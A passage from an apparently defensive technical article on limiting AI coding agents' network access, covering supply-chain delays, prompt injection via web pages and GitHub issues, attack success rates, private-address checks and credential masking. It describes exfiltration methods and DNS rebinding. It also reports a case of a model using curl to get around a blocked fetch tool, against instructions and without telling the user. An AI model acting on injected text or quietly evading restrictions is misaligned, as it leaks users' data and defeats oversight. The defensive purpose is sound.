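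A lockfile is a control that takes less work. It records the exact version of every dependency, usually with a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if the archive changes. The package manager rejects an archive whose hash doesn't match. Vaughan's example for Codex cloud reinstalls packages with pnpm, an alternative to npm, in a mode that stops with an error instead of updating the lockfile, so new malicious releases can't enter unnoticed.

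The hash shows only that the archive is the one recorded earlier. If the recorded version was malicious, the lockfile reproduces it on every machine. The lockfile also doesn't cover programs that an install script downloads separately, or packages the project has never used. In the shop repair the library was missing, so the agent may have to add a new entry, and the first version it picks becomes the trusted one.

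A minimum release age addresses that moment by refusing versions published too recently. Robert, who checked the dates in the npm registry, reports that pnpm introduced a 24-hour wait by default in April 2026. According to GitHub, its dependency update service, Dependabot, has by default waited at least three days before proposing a new version since July, but it proposes security fixes immediately. This delay applies only to Dependabot's proposals, so it doesn't affect an agent that runs `npm install`.

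Waiting before installing a new release works when someone else finds the malware first. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates that developers downloaded the malicious releases about 150 times before PyPI removed them. A 24-hour wait would have prevented those downloads, but slower campaigns go undetected for longer than any practical delay.

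| Attack | How long it lasted | Would a 24-hour wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | 31 minutes for one release, about 8 for the other | Yes |
| Tensorlake's npm package, October 2026 | Detected after about 11 minutes | Yes |
| DevGating, eight PyPI packages | Began on 25 September 2026, packages still available on 2 December | Only for installs on a release's first day |
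| MALFEX, eight npm packages | From August 2023 to at least October 2026 | Only for installs on a release's first day |

Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* explains that the DevGating packages appeared harmless when scanners tested them alone. The researchers who found them recommend testing a package together with the libraries that real projects load. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the MALFEX packages reached 40,000 downloads. A release-age rule can't stop an attacker who registers an invented name and waits until the package is old enough.

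If only pnpm enforces the delay on new releases and the sandbox allows the public registry, the agent can avoid the delay by installing with another package manager. It might do this only because the project's instructions mention npm. A mirror that holds back new releases applies the delay to every tool, as long as the sandbox has no other route to packages.

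## The open web: reading, sending and following instructions

A company can mirror a package registry and hold back new releases, but it can't do the same for the web. In the shop repair, the explanation for the changed rounding function might be in the library's documentation, a blog post or a forum thread. Arbitrary web access, the ability to reach hosts nobody reviewed in advance, lets the agent read whichever page helps.

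Open web access also combines two risks. Strangers can put instructions in the pages an agent reads, and unknown hosts can receive whatever it sends. If the agent reads untrusted pages but can't send anything out, a malicious page may get it to damage the code but not to leak it. If it can send things out but reads only trusted text, outsiders can't instruct it to send them data.

### Willison's three conditions

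In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The model can't reliably tell the developer's instructions from other text, so it may follow an attacker's planted instructions to send them private data. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

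A coding agent usually meets the first two conditions, access to private data and exposure to untrusted content, as soon as it starts work, because the company's repository is private and its dependencies contain text by outsiders. An egress rule fully removes the third condition, outbound communication, only if it covers every tool the agent can use. An allowlist only reduces the number of possible recipients. It also keeps some untrusted pages away from the agent, but packages and issue comments still arrive through permitted hosts. Protecting the private data requires file access rules and separate credentials.

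Willison lists 17 products in which researchers have found this kind of weakness, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of these weaknesses promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack to go undetected. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

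The three conditions account for data theft but not for damage to the code. An agent with no way to send data can still follow a web page's instruction to weaken a password check, so the developer has to review its changes.

### Four ways to give an agent web information

An agent can get information from the web without having general access to it. The four common arrangements differ in who makes the request and what data the request can send out.

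| Access | Who makes the request | What the page's author can influence | What can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cached search | The provider, which collected the page earlier | The text stored in the provider's index | A search query, which goes to the provider |
| Live fetch tool | The harness or the provider's servers | The text at the time of the visit | The requested address, which goes to the page's host |
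| Shell limited to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS | Any program in the sandbox | Text, and files that commands may run | Addresses and other request details, to any permitted host |
| Unrestricted shell | Any program in the sandbox | Text, and files that commands may run | Anything the commands can read, to any host |

Cached search, the default in Codex in May 2026, exposes the least. The query goes to OpenAI, which already receives the conversation. The page's author receives no data from the search and doesn't learn that an agent has read the page. The author can still plant instructions before OpenAI indexes the page, so OpenAI advises treating the results as untrusted. Cached search may miss a page published that morning, and it can't test whether an API works.

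Codex can also search live pages or run with search turned off. If a developer runs it with full access and no sandbox, search defaults to live. Removing the limits on commands therefore also exposes the agent to current web pages, unless the developer explicitly sets the search mode.

A live fetch tool, such as Claude Code's WebFetch, gives the agent the current page. WebFetch runs inside the Claude Code process and follows permission rules instead of the sandbox's allowlist. The page's host receives each requested address, so a misled agent can disclose data through the addresses it requests.

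Fetch tools still have an important advantage over shell access, because only the model can call them. A malicious package that runs during the tests can't use WebFetch to send out what it finds. If sandboxed commands can reach the web, though, the package can send the data itself without anyone having to mislead the model.

Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a case in which an agent could leak data through browsing alone. The security firm PromptArmor showed that a poisoned integration guide could lead Google's coding environment, Antigravity, to collect credentials and code and send them out by visiting a web page. A browsing tool can therefore send information out as well as bring it in. Applying the egress policy to the browser too would limit where the data could go, and keeping credentials out of the agent's reach would leave less to steal.

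How well a fetch tool's restrictions work also depends on what the shell can do. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a near-final version that couldn't open a site with WebFetch. It used curl in the shell instead, despite clear instructions not to fetch addresses that way, and didn't tell the user. A network rule that blocks the shell doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the internal model outputs it monitored.

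### Why read-only requests can still send data

Every web request has a method. GET retrieves a page, HEAD retrieves only information about the page, and OPTIONS checks which methods the server accepts. Requests that use other methods, such as POST, usually carry data in a separate part called the body. Codex cloud can block every method except GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. This appears to let an agent read the web without uploading anything, and it would have stopped the script in OpenAI's issue example, which sent the commit in a POST request.

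Addresses carry data too, so the argument's assumption that data travels only in request bodies is false. If someone searches a documentation site for "currency rounding", the words usually appear in the address, for example `https://docs.example.com/search?q=currency+rounding`. The server needs them to run the search, and its operator can record them. An access token is often short enough to fit in an address. GET is read-only in the sense that a well-behaved server doesn't change its records in response, but a GET request can still reveal data to the server.

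Willison makes the same point about images and links. Loading an image sends its URL to the image's host, and a link can carry data out even if the agent never opens it. When the developer clicks the link, the browser requests it from outside the sandbox, where the egress policy doesn't apply.

The value of a method limit therefore depends mainly on who runs the permitted hosts. If the agent can reach only a few sites with trustworthy operators, a secret in a URL would end up in logs that an attacker normally can't read. The limit also blocks the usual ways of posting a comment or uploading a file that an attacker could read. On the open web, the attacker can run the receiving host and read its logs, so the limit does little to protect a password or token. Copying a large repository this way would take many more requests, so monitoring would be more likely to detect it.

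OpenAI recommends restricting both domains and HTTP methods. In *Codex agent internet access* (2025), Willison also thought it wise to limit methods, because any of the 71 domains in the preset might offer a way to send data out. The two controls work better together, but shared hosting can still defeat them. If a permitted domain includes subdomains where customers run their own servers, those customers can read any data included in the URLs requested from them.

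The method limit also blocks some harmless reading. It stops git downloads and queries to the many GraphQL services that accept queries only through POST. A developer who wants the agent to query such a service has to permit POST, ideally for that host alone.

### Strangers' text on a reputable host

A host's good reputation doesn't make everyone who writes on it trustworthy. Anyone with an account can create a repository on github.com, and strangers can open issues or comment on many public projects. If the shop's agent looks up the rounding library on GitHub, it may read the maintainers' documentation and a stranger's bug report in the same session, and a domain rule treats both pages alike.

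Even a rule that allows only URLs under the library's own GitHub repository lets in text written by outsiders, because GitHub puts their issues under the same address. To keep that text out, the developer would have to block the issue pages, which are often the best place to learn about a recent bug.

The agent may also receive text that the developer can't see. GitHub's pages don't display HTML comments (notes in the source that browsers hide), but most agents receive the raw text. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text. They filtered the results with two language models, removed text from projects' own templates, and reviewed every remaining item by hand.

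Researchers found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems, but only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items. Most of the others were projects' messages to their own agents. The attacks were often deliberate. More than half targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated builds, and one in five named the target's real tools or output fields. One attack, in an issue opened on Google's Gemini CLI repository in July 2026, looked like an ordinary bug report but tried to obtain an access token.

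The study counts only hidden text, so it misses attacks written in plain view, like the one in OpenAI's example. It also doesn't show how often hidden text has led to theft. The researchers replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the HTML comments. Removing these comments before an agent reads the page is therefore a simple defence that takes nothing away from human readers, though visible instructions need other defences.

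A single service can also meet all three of Willison's conditions. He cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests. In the attack he describes, an outsider put instructions in an issue, and the agent followed them and exposed private data in a pull request. Every step could use the same permitted service, so a hostname rule couldn't have allowed some steps and blocked others. A token limited to the repository the agent was working on would have kept the other private repositories out of reach.

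### How often injected instructions work

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the injected instructions. The rate depends heavily on the attacker, the number of attempts and the defences, so figures from different tests are hard to compare.

Of the newer models' system cards, the one for Opus 5 has the most detailed results for coding. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, to make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It ran the tests with and without probes, an extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. The figures below are for models using extended thinking, where they reason at length before acting.

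| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Opus 5's rate was only 0.56%, or about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, but the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. Probes reduced that share to a tenth. The number for Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11 with probes, so small differences in this table probably mean little.

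Anthropic considers the test generous to the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the target's setup and risk detection if they keep trying. However, Shade had refined its attacks on the same scenarios against earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports, but it also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (October 2026) reports an improvement in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

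The Opus 5 card also compares models from several companies on a fixed set of attacks that isn't specific to coding. An attacker with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. Anthropic is comparing its own product with a competitor's, and it warns in the card that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security.

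Papers from outside the two companies report much higher rates for coding agents, mostly with older models. *Beyond the Payload* placed the injected text in a test file, *AutoRedClaw* used standard cases of indirect injection, and *CARI* delivered the text while a program was running.

| Paper | Agent | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Payload* (2026) | Codex | GPT-5.5 | 45.0% |
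| | Codex | GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| | OpenCode | GPT-5.4 | 11.8% |
| | Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% |
| *AutoRedClaw* (2026) | Codex | GPT-5.4 | 23.3% |
| | Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% |
| *CARI* (2026) | Codex | GPT-5.4-mini | 61.3% |
| | Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% |

Each figure in the first paper comes from about 40 runs or fewer, so a few different outcomes could change it noticeably. Even so, GPT-5.4 was far easier to mislead in Codex than in OpenCode, which suggests that the surrounding harness matters as well as the model. Codex with GPT-5.5 raised an alert in only 2.5% of these runs, so the developer often wouldn't have noticed an attack. In *AutoRedClaw*, Claude Code's attack rate was lower, but it also completed only 36.7% of its tasks under attack, compared with 70.0% for Codex.

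The averages also hide large differences between requests. In *CARI*, neither product carried out the request to change file permissions, but both installed an untrusted dependency in at least 93.3% of attempts. The installations are among the more worrying results for an agent with registry access, because an installed dependency can run its own code.

The kind of environment matters as much as the request. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding test published in February 2026. When the same model ran in a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts. A good result in one setting is weak evidence for another, and an agent that reads web pages through a browser is closer to the graphical system than to the coding test.

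Strong results in a vendor's test may also not predict how well a defence will handle a new attack. Claude's auto mode combines probes with a classifier that blocks actions it considers dangerous. In Anthropic's browser test of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero. A month later, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) described an attack on Claude Code by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time. Auto mode relied on its checks to recognise harmful code before the agent ran it. In a few cases, auto mode prevented the agent from stopping the code. A narrow egress policy would limit where such code could connect, even if the classifier missed it.

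According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Newer models are clearly harder to mislead, and an attack success rate below 1% may be good enough for a task that exposes little worth stealing. A company whose agent can read production credentials should assume that some injected instruction will eventually succeed.

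### When open access is reasonable

The main argument for open access is that a model's knowledge goes out of date. Libraries keep changing after its training data ends, so an agent without web access may write code for an outdated version. Documentation helps even more with an API the model has never seen. Sometimes the agent also has to send a real request to find out what a service returns. An agent that can't check may guess, and wrong guesses waste time and introduce bugs.

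A narrow allowlist works badly for the open web. One search can lead to a dozen sites, and asking the developer to approve each one can cause approval fatigue. Cached search avoids most of these decisions when the agent only needs to read, but it doesn't help when the agent has to call an API.

Open access is reasonable when the code is public or of no value to outsiders, and the environment contains no credentials beyond a limited test key and has no route to internal services. The environment should also be disposable, and someone should review the agent's changes before anyone else runs them. A student building a public demo on a temporary virtual machine could meet all these conditions. A developer's everyday laptop rarely meets them, because the agent can usually read other projects and saved credentials there.

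Companies with private code can often split the work between two sessions. The first researches an unfamiliar API with open web access and a small sample project, and the second applies the results to the private code with no web access. The second session still reads untrusted text, because the first session's notes may contain injected instructions, but it can't send the private code to an unknown host as long as its fetch tools are also off.

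OpenAI is more restrictive with its own staff. It wrote in May 2026 that it doesn't run Codex with open-ended outbound access. Its example configuration limits search to cached results, allows a few expected domains and blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text. Unfamiliar domains need approval.

For the shop repair, cached search would probably show how the rounding function changed. If the release is too new to be in the index, the developer can allow the library's documentation site or paste the relevant page into the conversation. Pasting opens no new connection, but the developer should copy the text as displayed, since the page's source may contain hidden instructions.

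## Internal services and private code: denying by default

The staging database in the shop repair differs from a package registry or a documentation site because the company wants nobody outside to reach it. The same goes for build servers, internal wikis and the company's private code repositories. Outsiders usually can't connect to these services, but they can write text that the agent reads, and the agent may be able to connect on their behalf. A policy should therefore refuse internal destinations by default and permit a single service when a task needs it.

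### Where the agent runs

An egress rule can block a connection that the network would otherwise carry, but it can't create a route. Without rules, an agent on a developer's laptop can reach the office network, the router and other devices at home, and the company's VPN when the developer is logged in. A self-hosted runner, a machine on which a company runs automated jobs for its code host, may have wider access if it shares a network with production servers.

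A vendor's cloud sandbox usually starts outside the company's network. In July 2026, each Claude Code cloud session ran on a fresh virtual machine managed by Anthropic. If the company's staging database is at 10.20.0.15, that address reaches nothing or an unrelated machine from the session, and adding the database to the session's allowed domains doesn't change this. The company could give the database a public address, but that would expose it to everyone else. It is often easier to use a temporary database instead. PostgreSQL comes installed in these sessions, so the agent can start one and load a few sample price records.

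The network an agent uses can change while the interface stays the same. Anthropic's Remote Control shows a session in the same web and mobile apps, but the session runs on the developer's machine and uses that machine's network. Docker users can move a sandbox from their machine to Docker's cloud. According to Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* (September 2026), locally added rules don't transfer, so developers have to block the same destinations again.

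According to GitHub, Copilot's firewall also works only inside the GitHub Actions appliance, GitHub's environment for automated jobs. A company can't rely on it for processes that run elsewhere.

### Private, link-local and metadata addresses

Some address ranges work only from a particular place on the network. In March 2026, Docker's default policy blocked all the ranges below.

| Kind of address | Ranges | Who can normally connect | What an agent might find |
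|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16, fc00::/7 | Machines on the same organisation's or home's network | Databases, build servers, routers |
| Link-local | 169.254.0.0/16, fe80::/10 | Machines on the same local link | Nearby devices, and the metadata endpoint on cloud machines |
| Loopback | 127.0.0.0/8, ::1 | Programs on the same machine | Development servers, debuggers |

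The metadata endpoint, commonly 169.254.169.254, is the most sensitive of the link-local addresses. A program on a cloud machine can request the machine's configuration from it, and often temporary credentials with whatever rights the company gave the machine. Laptops usually have nothing at this address, so the risk mainly concerns agents on cloud machines and build runners. Blocking the address keeps sandboxed commands from getting these credentials. The company should also give the machine only the rights its jobs need, in case the block fails.

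Many internal services rely on the network for access control. A team may run a dashboard without a password because the company's firewall keeps outsiders away. This assumes that every program inside the firewall acts for an employee, which stops being true once an agent can follow a stranger's instructions. The team can add a login to the dashboard, but few companies will do this for every old service, so the egress policy has to protect the rest.

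Blocking private ranges doesn't protect every internal service. Some companies put a service at a public address and accept connections only from the office's own address. An egress proxy that blocks only private ranges lets an agent in the office connect to this service as it would to any other website, and the service accepts the connection because it comes from the office. An allowlist prevents this, because the proxy refuses any host that isn't on the list.

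In August 2026, Docker described its Open preset as allowing all outbound traffic and mentioned no exception for private ranges. A developer who picks Open to restore the old default may therefore also give the agent access to the office network. Deny rules for the private ranges would block that access, but they would also override any allow rule for the staging database. Starting from Balanced and adding an allow rule for `10.20.0.15:5432` avoids this.

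### Checking the address behind a name

Whoever controls a hostname decides which address it resolves to, so the owner of an allowlisted name can point it at an internal machine, deliberately or by mistake. A proxy can catch this by looking up the name and checking the address against a second set of rules. Docker's check in March 2026 also caught other names for localhost, such as `ip6-localhost`, which a rule for the name "localhost" would miss.

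Codex and Claude Code both check the resolved address, but they treat private addresses differently. Suppose the shop's team also offers its price records through an internal web service, prices.corp.example, at 10.20.0.15. The table compares four requests through each product's proxy. For these requests, Codex's policy proxy is on with its default local settings, and Claude Code is at version 2.1.284 or later and uses no corporate proxy.

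| Request | Codex, May 2026 | Claude Code, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prices.corp.example, on the allowlist, resolves to 10.20.0.15 | Refuses | Connects |
| shop.test, on the allowlist, resolves to 127.0.0.1 | Refuses | Refuses, unless 127.0.0.1 is also on the list |
| The metadata endpoint at 169.254.169.254, not on the list | Refuses | Treats the address like any other unlisted host, but refuses an allowed name that resolves to it |
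| 10.20.0.15 as a plain address, not on the list | Refuses | Treats it like any other unlisted host |

Anthropic permits access to an intranet hostname if it is on the allowlist. Its local-address check covers only loopback addresses, link-local addresses and the machine's own addresses. OpenAI requires a separate decision before a Codex command can reach any private address, even if the hostname is on the allowlist. OpenAI's documentation still had these rules in June 2026.

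Claude Code's approach is convenient for a company with an internal package mirror, since the mirror needs only one entry on the list. It is safe as long as the company trusts whoever controls each name on the list. If the list contains a broad public wildcard, a stranger's hostname could match it and resolve to a machine on the office network. Codex would refuse that connection, because wildcard rules don't count as exceptions for local or private addresses.

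Codex's stricter default can lead developers to make a wider exception, though. A developer who needs prices.corp.example can turn on the local-binding setting, but this also opens other local and private destinations. The narrower option is to add an allow rule for 10.20.0.15 and have the test connect to that address instead of the hostname. This may fail over HTTPS, because the server's certificate usually covers only the hostname. If a company's agents need several internal services, nearly everyone there may turn on the broad setting.

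That setting apparently also opens link-local addresses, since OpenAI lists them among the destinations it blocks when the setting is off. On a cloud machine, a firewall rule outside the sandbox should therefore block the metadata endpoint before anyone turns the setting on.

In Claude Code, the resolved-address check applies only to hostnames. If a command requests a plain IP address, the allowlist and the permission mode determine whether it can connect. In the ordinary interactive mode, the developer gets a prompt before the command connects to an unlisted host, but in `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips most approvals, it connects without one, apparently even to the metadata endpoint. Anyone who uses that mode on a cloud machine should turn on the strict allowlist, which refuses unlisted hosts in every mode, or add the endpoint's address to the denied domains.

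Both products' rules depend on the version or settings in use. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to. Codex has newer permission profiles that combine file and network rules. However, OpenAI documented in July 2026 that Codex ignores a default profile if any loaded configuration file contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting. A team that puts its network rules in a profile should check that none of its configuration files contain that setting.

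### The limits of a check before connecting

A resolved-address check works only if the connection goes to the address the proxy checked. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a hostname's owner can change the DNS answer between the check and the connection, so that a name that first resolved to a public address later resolves to a private one.

The proxy can prevent it by pinning the address, which means looking the name up once and connecting only to the address that passed. OpenAI calls Codex's check "best-effort" and says it reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because Codex doesn't pin addresses all the way through the connection. Codex also blocks a name if the lookup fails or times out, so a broken DNS server stops the agent's work instead of weakening the check.

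Anthropic says Claude Code refuses a name that resolves "only" to local addresses, but doesn't say what happens when a name resolves to both local and public addresses. The check also doesn't apply when Claude Code forwards traffic to a corporate proxy. That proxy looks up the name from its own place on the network, where 127.0.0.1 means the proxy's own machine, so the company has to block local addresses at the proxy. A custom proxy that replaces Claude Code's built-in one also needs its own check.

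Where hostile DNS is a concern, OpenAI also recommends controls at a lower layer. A firewall outside the sandbox can check every packet's destination address against the forbidden ranges, regardless of what the name resolved to earlier. Winninger's prototype does this by always dropping packets from the agent's user account to private addresses.

Such a rule is harder to add to Claude Code's local sandbox, because the proxy runs outside the sandbox on the developer's machine. A firewall rule based on the user account can't distinguish the proxy's traffic from that of the developer's browser, so blocking private addresses for the proxy would also block them for the developer. The rule works better when the whole agent has its own account, container or virtual machine. The metadata endpoint is easier to block, since few programs on a development machine need it.

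### Default-deny rules in Kubernetes

Companies that run agents on their own servers often use Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. An agent's pod can normally connect to other pods and to the internet. A Kubernetes network policy can block all outbound connections from the pods it selects, and further rules can then allow specific destinations. The policy works only if the cluster's network plugin enforces it.

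Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes default-deny rules for agents that administer clusters, and the same rules would suit a coding agent in a pod. The agent may reach three destinations:

- the cluster's DNS service;
- a gateway that checks the agent's requests to its tools;
- the model provider's hostname on port 443.

Separate pods run the code that the agent generates, and they normally have no external access.

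The standard network policy identifies outside destinations only by address range, which works badly for a model provider whose addresses change. Podala Narasimha therefore uses Cilium, a network plugin that accepts hostnames. Cilium monitors the pod's DNS lookups and allows traffic to the addresses returned for permitted hostnames.

The paper's example still lets the pod look up any name, which is safe only if the lookups carry nothing sensitive. A queried name can leave the cluster, so allowing lookups only for the names the pod needs would be safer.

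Support for hostname rules varied among the three large cloud providers in late 2026, according to Podala Narasimha.

| Kubernetes service | Rules by hostname | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google GKE | Built in, with Google's newer networking system | At most 50 resolved addresses per hostname |
| Azure AKS | A paid add-on that requires Cilium-based networking | Possible slowdowns above about 1,000 requests per second per pod |
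| Amazon EKS | Not in Amazon's own network plugin | The company has to install Cilium or force traffic through an egress proxy |

All three providers also offer private connections to their model services, which let the agent reach its model at a private address without using the public internet. A company that blocks every private range would cut off this connection, so it needs an exception for that address.

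In this design, the agent's pod can't connect to the Kubernetes API server, which controls the cluster. Only tool servers behind the gateway can, and they hold the necessary credentials. A misled agent can still ask a tool to make a harmful change, but the gateway can examine the request first. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design stops attacks or how much it slows agents down.

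### Private code behind a GitHub proxy

Running an agent in a vendor's cloud keeps it away from the company's internal services, but not from the company's code. A Claude Code cloud session starts with a copy of the repository, and the agent usually has to send its changes back to GitHub. Permitting github.com and giving the agent the developer's token would allow this, but the agent could then access every repository the token covers.

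Anthropic's GitHub proxy, described by Anthropic in July 2026, avoids giving the agent that token. When the agent has repaired the checkout page and runs `git push`, the request goes through these steps:

1. The git client in the virtual machine sends the proxy a scoped credential, which stands in for the developer's real GitHub token.
2. The proxy verifies the credential.
3. The proxy permits the push only if it goes to the session's current working branch.
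4. The proxy replaces the scoped credential with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

Requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories attached to the session. If the user hasn't set a token, the variables that normally hold one contain the text `proxy-injected`. GitHub's command-line tool works with this placeholder because the proxy replaces it on outgoing requests. A script that reads the variable gets only the placeholder.

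The protection is weaker if the user supplies a token. Claude Code passes that token unchanged into the virtual machine, where the agent's commands can read it. If the token leaks, someone can use it from another machine, where Anthropic's proxy can't restrict its use. A user who can't avoid supplying a token should choose one limited to the repositories and actions the task needs.

It is also unclear whether the repository limit applies to cloning and fetching code. Anthropic says these "work normally" and describes the limit only for API requests and release files. A company with particularly sensitive repositories should test whether a session can clone one that isn't attached. It could also restrict Anthropic's access in GitHub itself, a control that doesn't depend on the proxy.

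The branch limit keeps the agent from changing the main branch directly, but a push can still start an automated build. If the build system gives deployment credentials to builds from any new branch, the agent's unreviewed code can use them. The company can prevent this by giving the credentials only to builds of reviewed code.

### Secrets the agent can use but not read

Credential masking applies the same idea to other services. A sandboxed command gets a placeholder instead of a password or token, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to named hosts. The proxy has to read the request to do this, so it must terminate TLS.

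Anthropic documented masking for Claude Code's local sandbox in October 2026. In its example, the user masks the variable `GH_TOKEN` and lists api.github.com under `injectHosts`. A command that prints the variable shows only the placeholder, but its requests to api.github.com carry the real token. If the command sends the variable to another host, that host gets the placeholder, which is useless outside the session. api.github.com must also be on the allowlist, because listing a host under `injectHosts` doesn't allow connections to it.

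Leaving out the optional `injectHosts` list is risky because Claude Code then inserts the secret's real value for every host in `allowedDomains`. If the developer later adds a documentation site for the agent to read, that site also becomes a permitted recipient of the token. Listing the hosts for each secret lets the developer allow a new site without also permitting it to receive the token.

A repository's own settings can't configure masking, since a downloaded project could otherwise specify which hosts receive the developer's secrets. If TLS termination is off, the proxy forwards the placeholder to the server unchanged, so the login fails without exposing the secret.

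For some credentials, replacing a placeholder with the real key isn't enough. Amazon's cloud services require a signature that the client calculates from the request and a secret key. A signature calculated from a placeholder stays wrong even if the real key is inserted afterwards, so Claude Code's proxy signs the request again with the real key. This works only if the user has masked both parts of the credential. It can't do this for streaming uploads or presigned URLs, so those requests fail.

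Masking a file is less reliable than masking a variable. On Linux, Claude Code can replace only the secret part of a configuration file, which the user identifies with a pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, the default setting leaves the real file readable. A user who expects the file to contain a secret should change that setting to `deny`. On macOS, sandboxed commands can't read the file at all, so tools that need it fail. Claude Code's Read tool runs outside the sandbox, so it needs a separate rule to block it from reading the file.

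Docker's *Manage credentials* (August 2026) describes a similar way of inserting credentials in its sandboxes. The proxy on the host finds the stored secret for a service and overwrites the request's authentication header with it. For GitHub, Docker suggests using the token from the developer's own GitHub command-line tool. The agent can't read that token, but it can use it on several GitHub hosts for anything the token and the network rules permit. A developer with access to fifty repositories may be giving the agent the same access while believing that masking the token has limited it.

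Docker also has an experimental option for custom secrets, where the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret anywhere in a request. This helps with services that expect the secret in the body, but it assumes that the receiving host keeps the value secret wherever it appears. Hosts that store and display users' text don't, so Docker's usual method is safer for them because it puts the credential only in the authentication header.

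| Method | What the sandbox has | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's GitHub proxy, July 2026 | A scoped credential or a placeholder | Push to one branch, and use the API for attached repositories |
| Claude Code's masking, October 2026 | A placeholder | Anything the real credential allows at the hosts that receive it |
| Docker's stored secrets, August 2026 | A placeholder | Anything the real credential and the network rules allow at the service's hosts |
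| Docker's SSH agent forwarding, August 2026 | Access to signatures, but no private key | Log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules permit |

Masking probably won't help with the staging database. Database drivers usually don't send web requests, so Claude Code's proxy has no request in which to replace the password. An account made for the task, with few permissions and a short-lived password, would limit the damage from a leak.

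### Reaching a service and having authority over it

An egress policy controls whether the agent can connect to a service, while the service itself limits what the agent may do once connected, usually by checking its credentials. Companies need to set both limits, since neither can replace the other.

Blocking a connection keeps the agent from using a production password inside the sandbox, but if the agent can read the password and send it to a permitted host, an attacker can use it from elsewhere. Even without a password, the agent may be able to change data on an internal service that trusts everyone on the network. Masking a credential prevents the agent from copying it, but the agent can still do everything the credential allows.

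An agent can also have more authority than the person using it. Suppose a junior employee isn't allowed to change production settings, but the agent's account is. The agent could make the change because the employee asks it to, or because it follows instructions in text it reads during the task. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

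Podala Narasimha proposes limiting each request to what both the employee and the agent are allowed to do. The gateway exchanges the employee's token for a narrower one that identifies them both, and the tool server enforces the limit. Employees then can't gain new rights by using the agent, and a senior employee's request doesn't give the agent full administrative access.

Even a well-chosen role may be too broad, because the harm can depend on a single value. In Kubernetes, a role that lets an agent change how many copies of a service are running also lets the agent stop the service by setting that number to zero. Podala Narasimha adds an admission policy, a rule the API server applies to the content of each requested change. The policy rejects zero but permits other numbers, and it still applies if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token.

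In one of the paper's hypothetical attacks, a log message contains an instruction to free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. The gateway should refuse the request, and the admission policy should reject it if the gateway's rules are wrong. But neither control can detect whether a permitted action is sensible. If the agent misreads an error and restarts a healthy service, the request looks the same as one for a useful restart. The paper therefore requires human approval for restarts in production, and ties each approval to the exact action and values so the agent can't reuse it for something else.

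For the shop repair, an account that can only read the price table would keep the test suite from emptying the staging database. But the agent could still read every price record and send it to its model provider. If the records include confidential supplier prices, a temporary database with invented prices would be safer and probably enough to find a rounding error.

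## Who may widen the policy

In the shop repair example, the developer can add a documentation site to the allowlist. Depending on the product, a settings file in the shop's repository, a reviewing model or the company's administrator can also add one. Even a well-chosen list protects little if the wrong party can extend it, so a company has to decide both what the rules permit and who may change them.

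A rule that removes access may stop the agent's work, but it doesn't give data a new way out. Products therefore tend to let almost anyone add restrictions but limit who can add permissions.

### What each party can change

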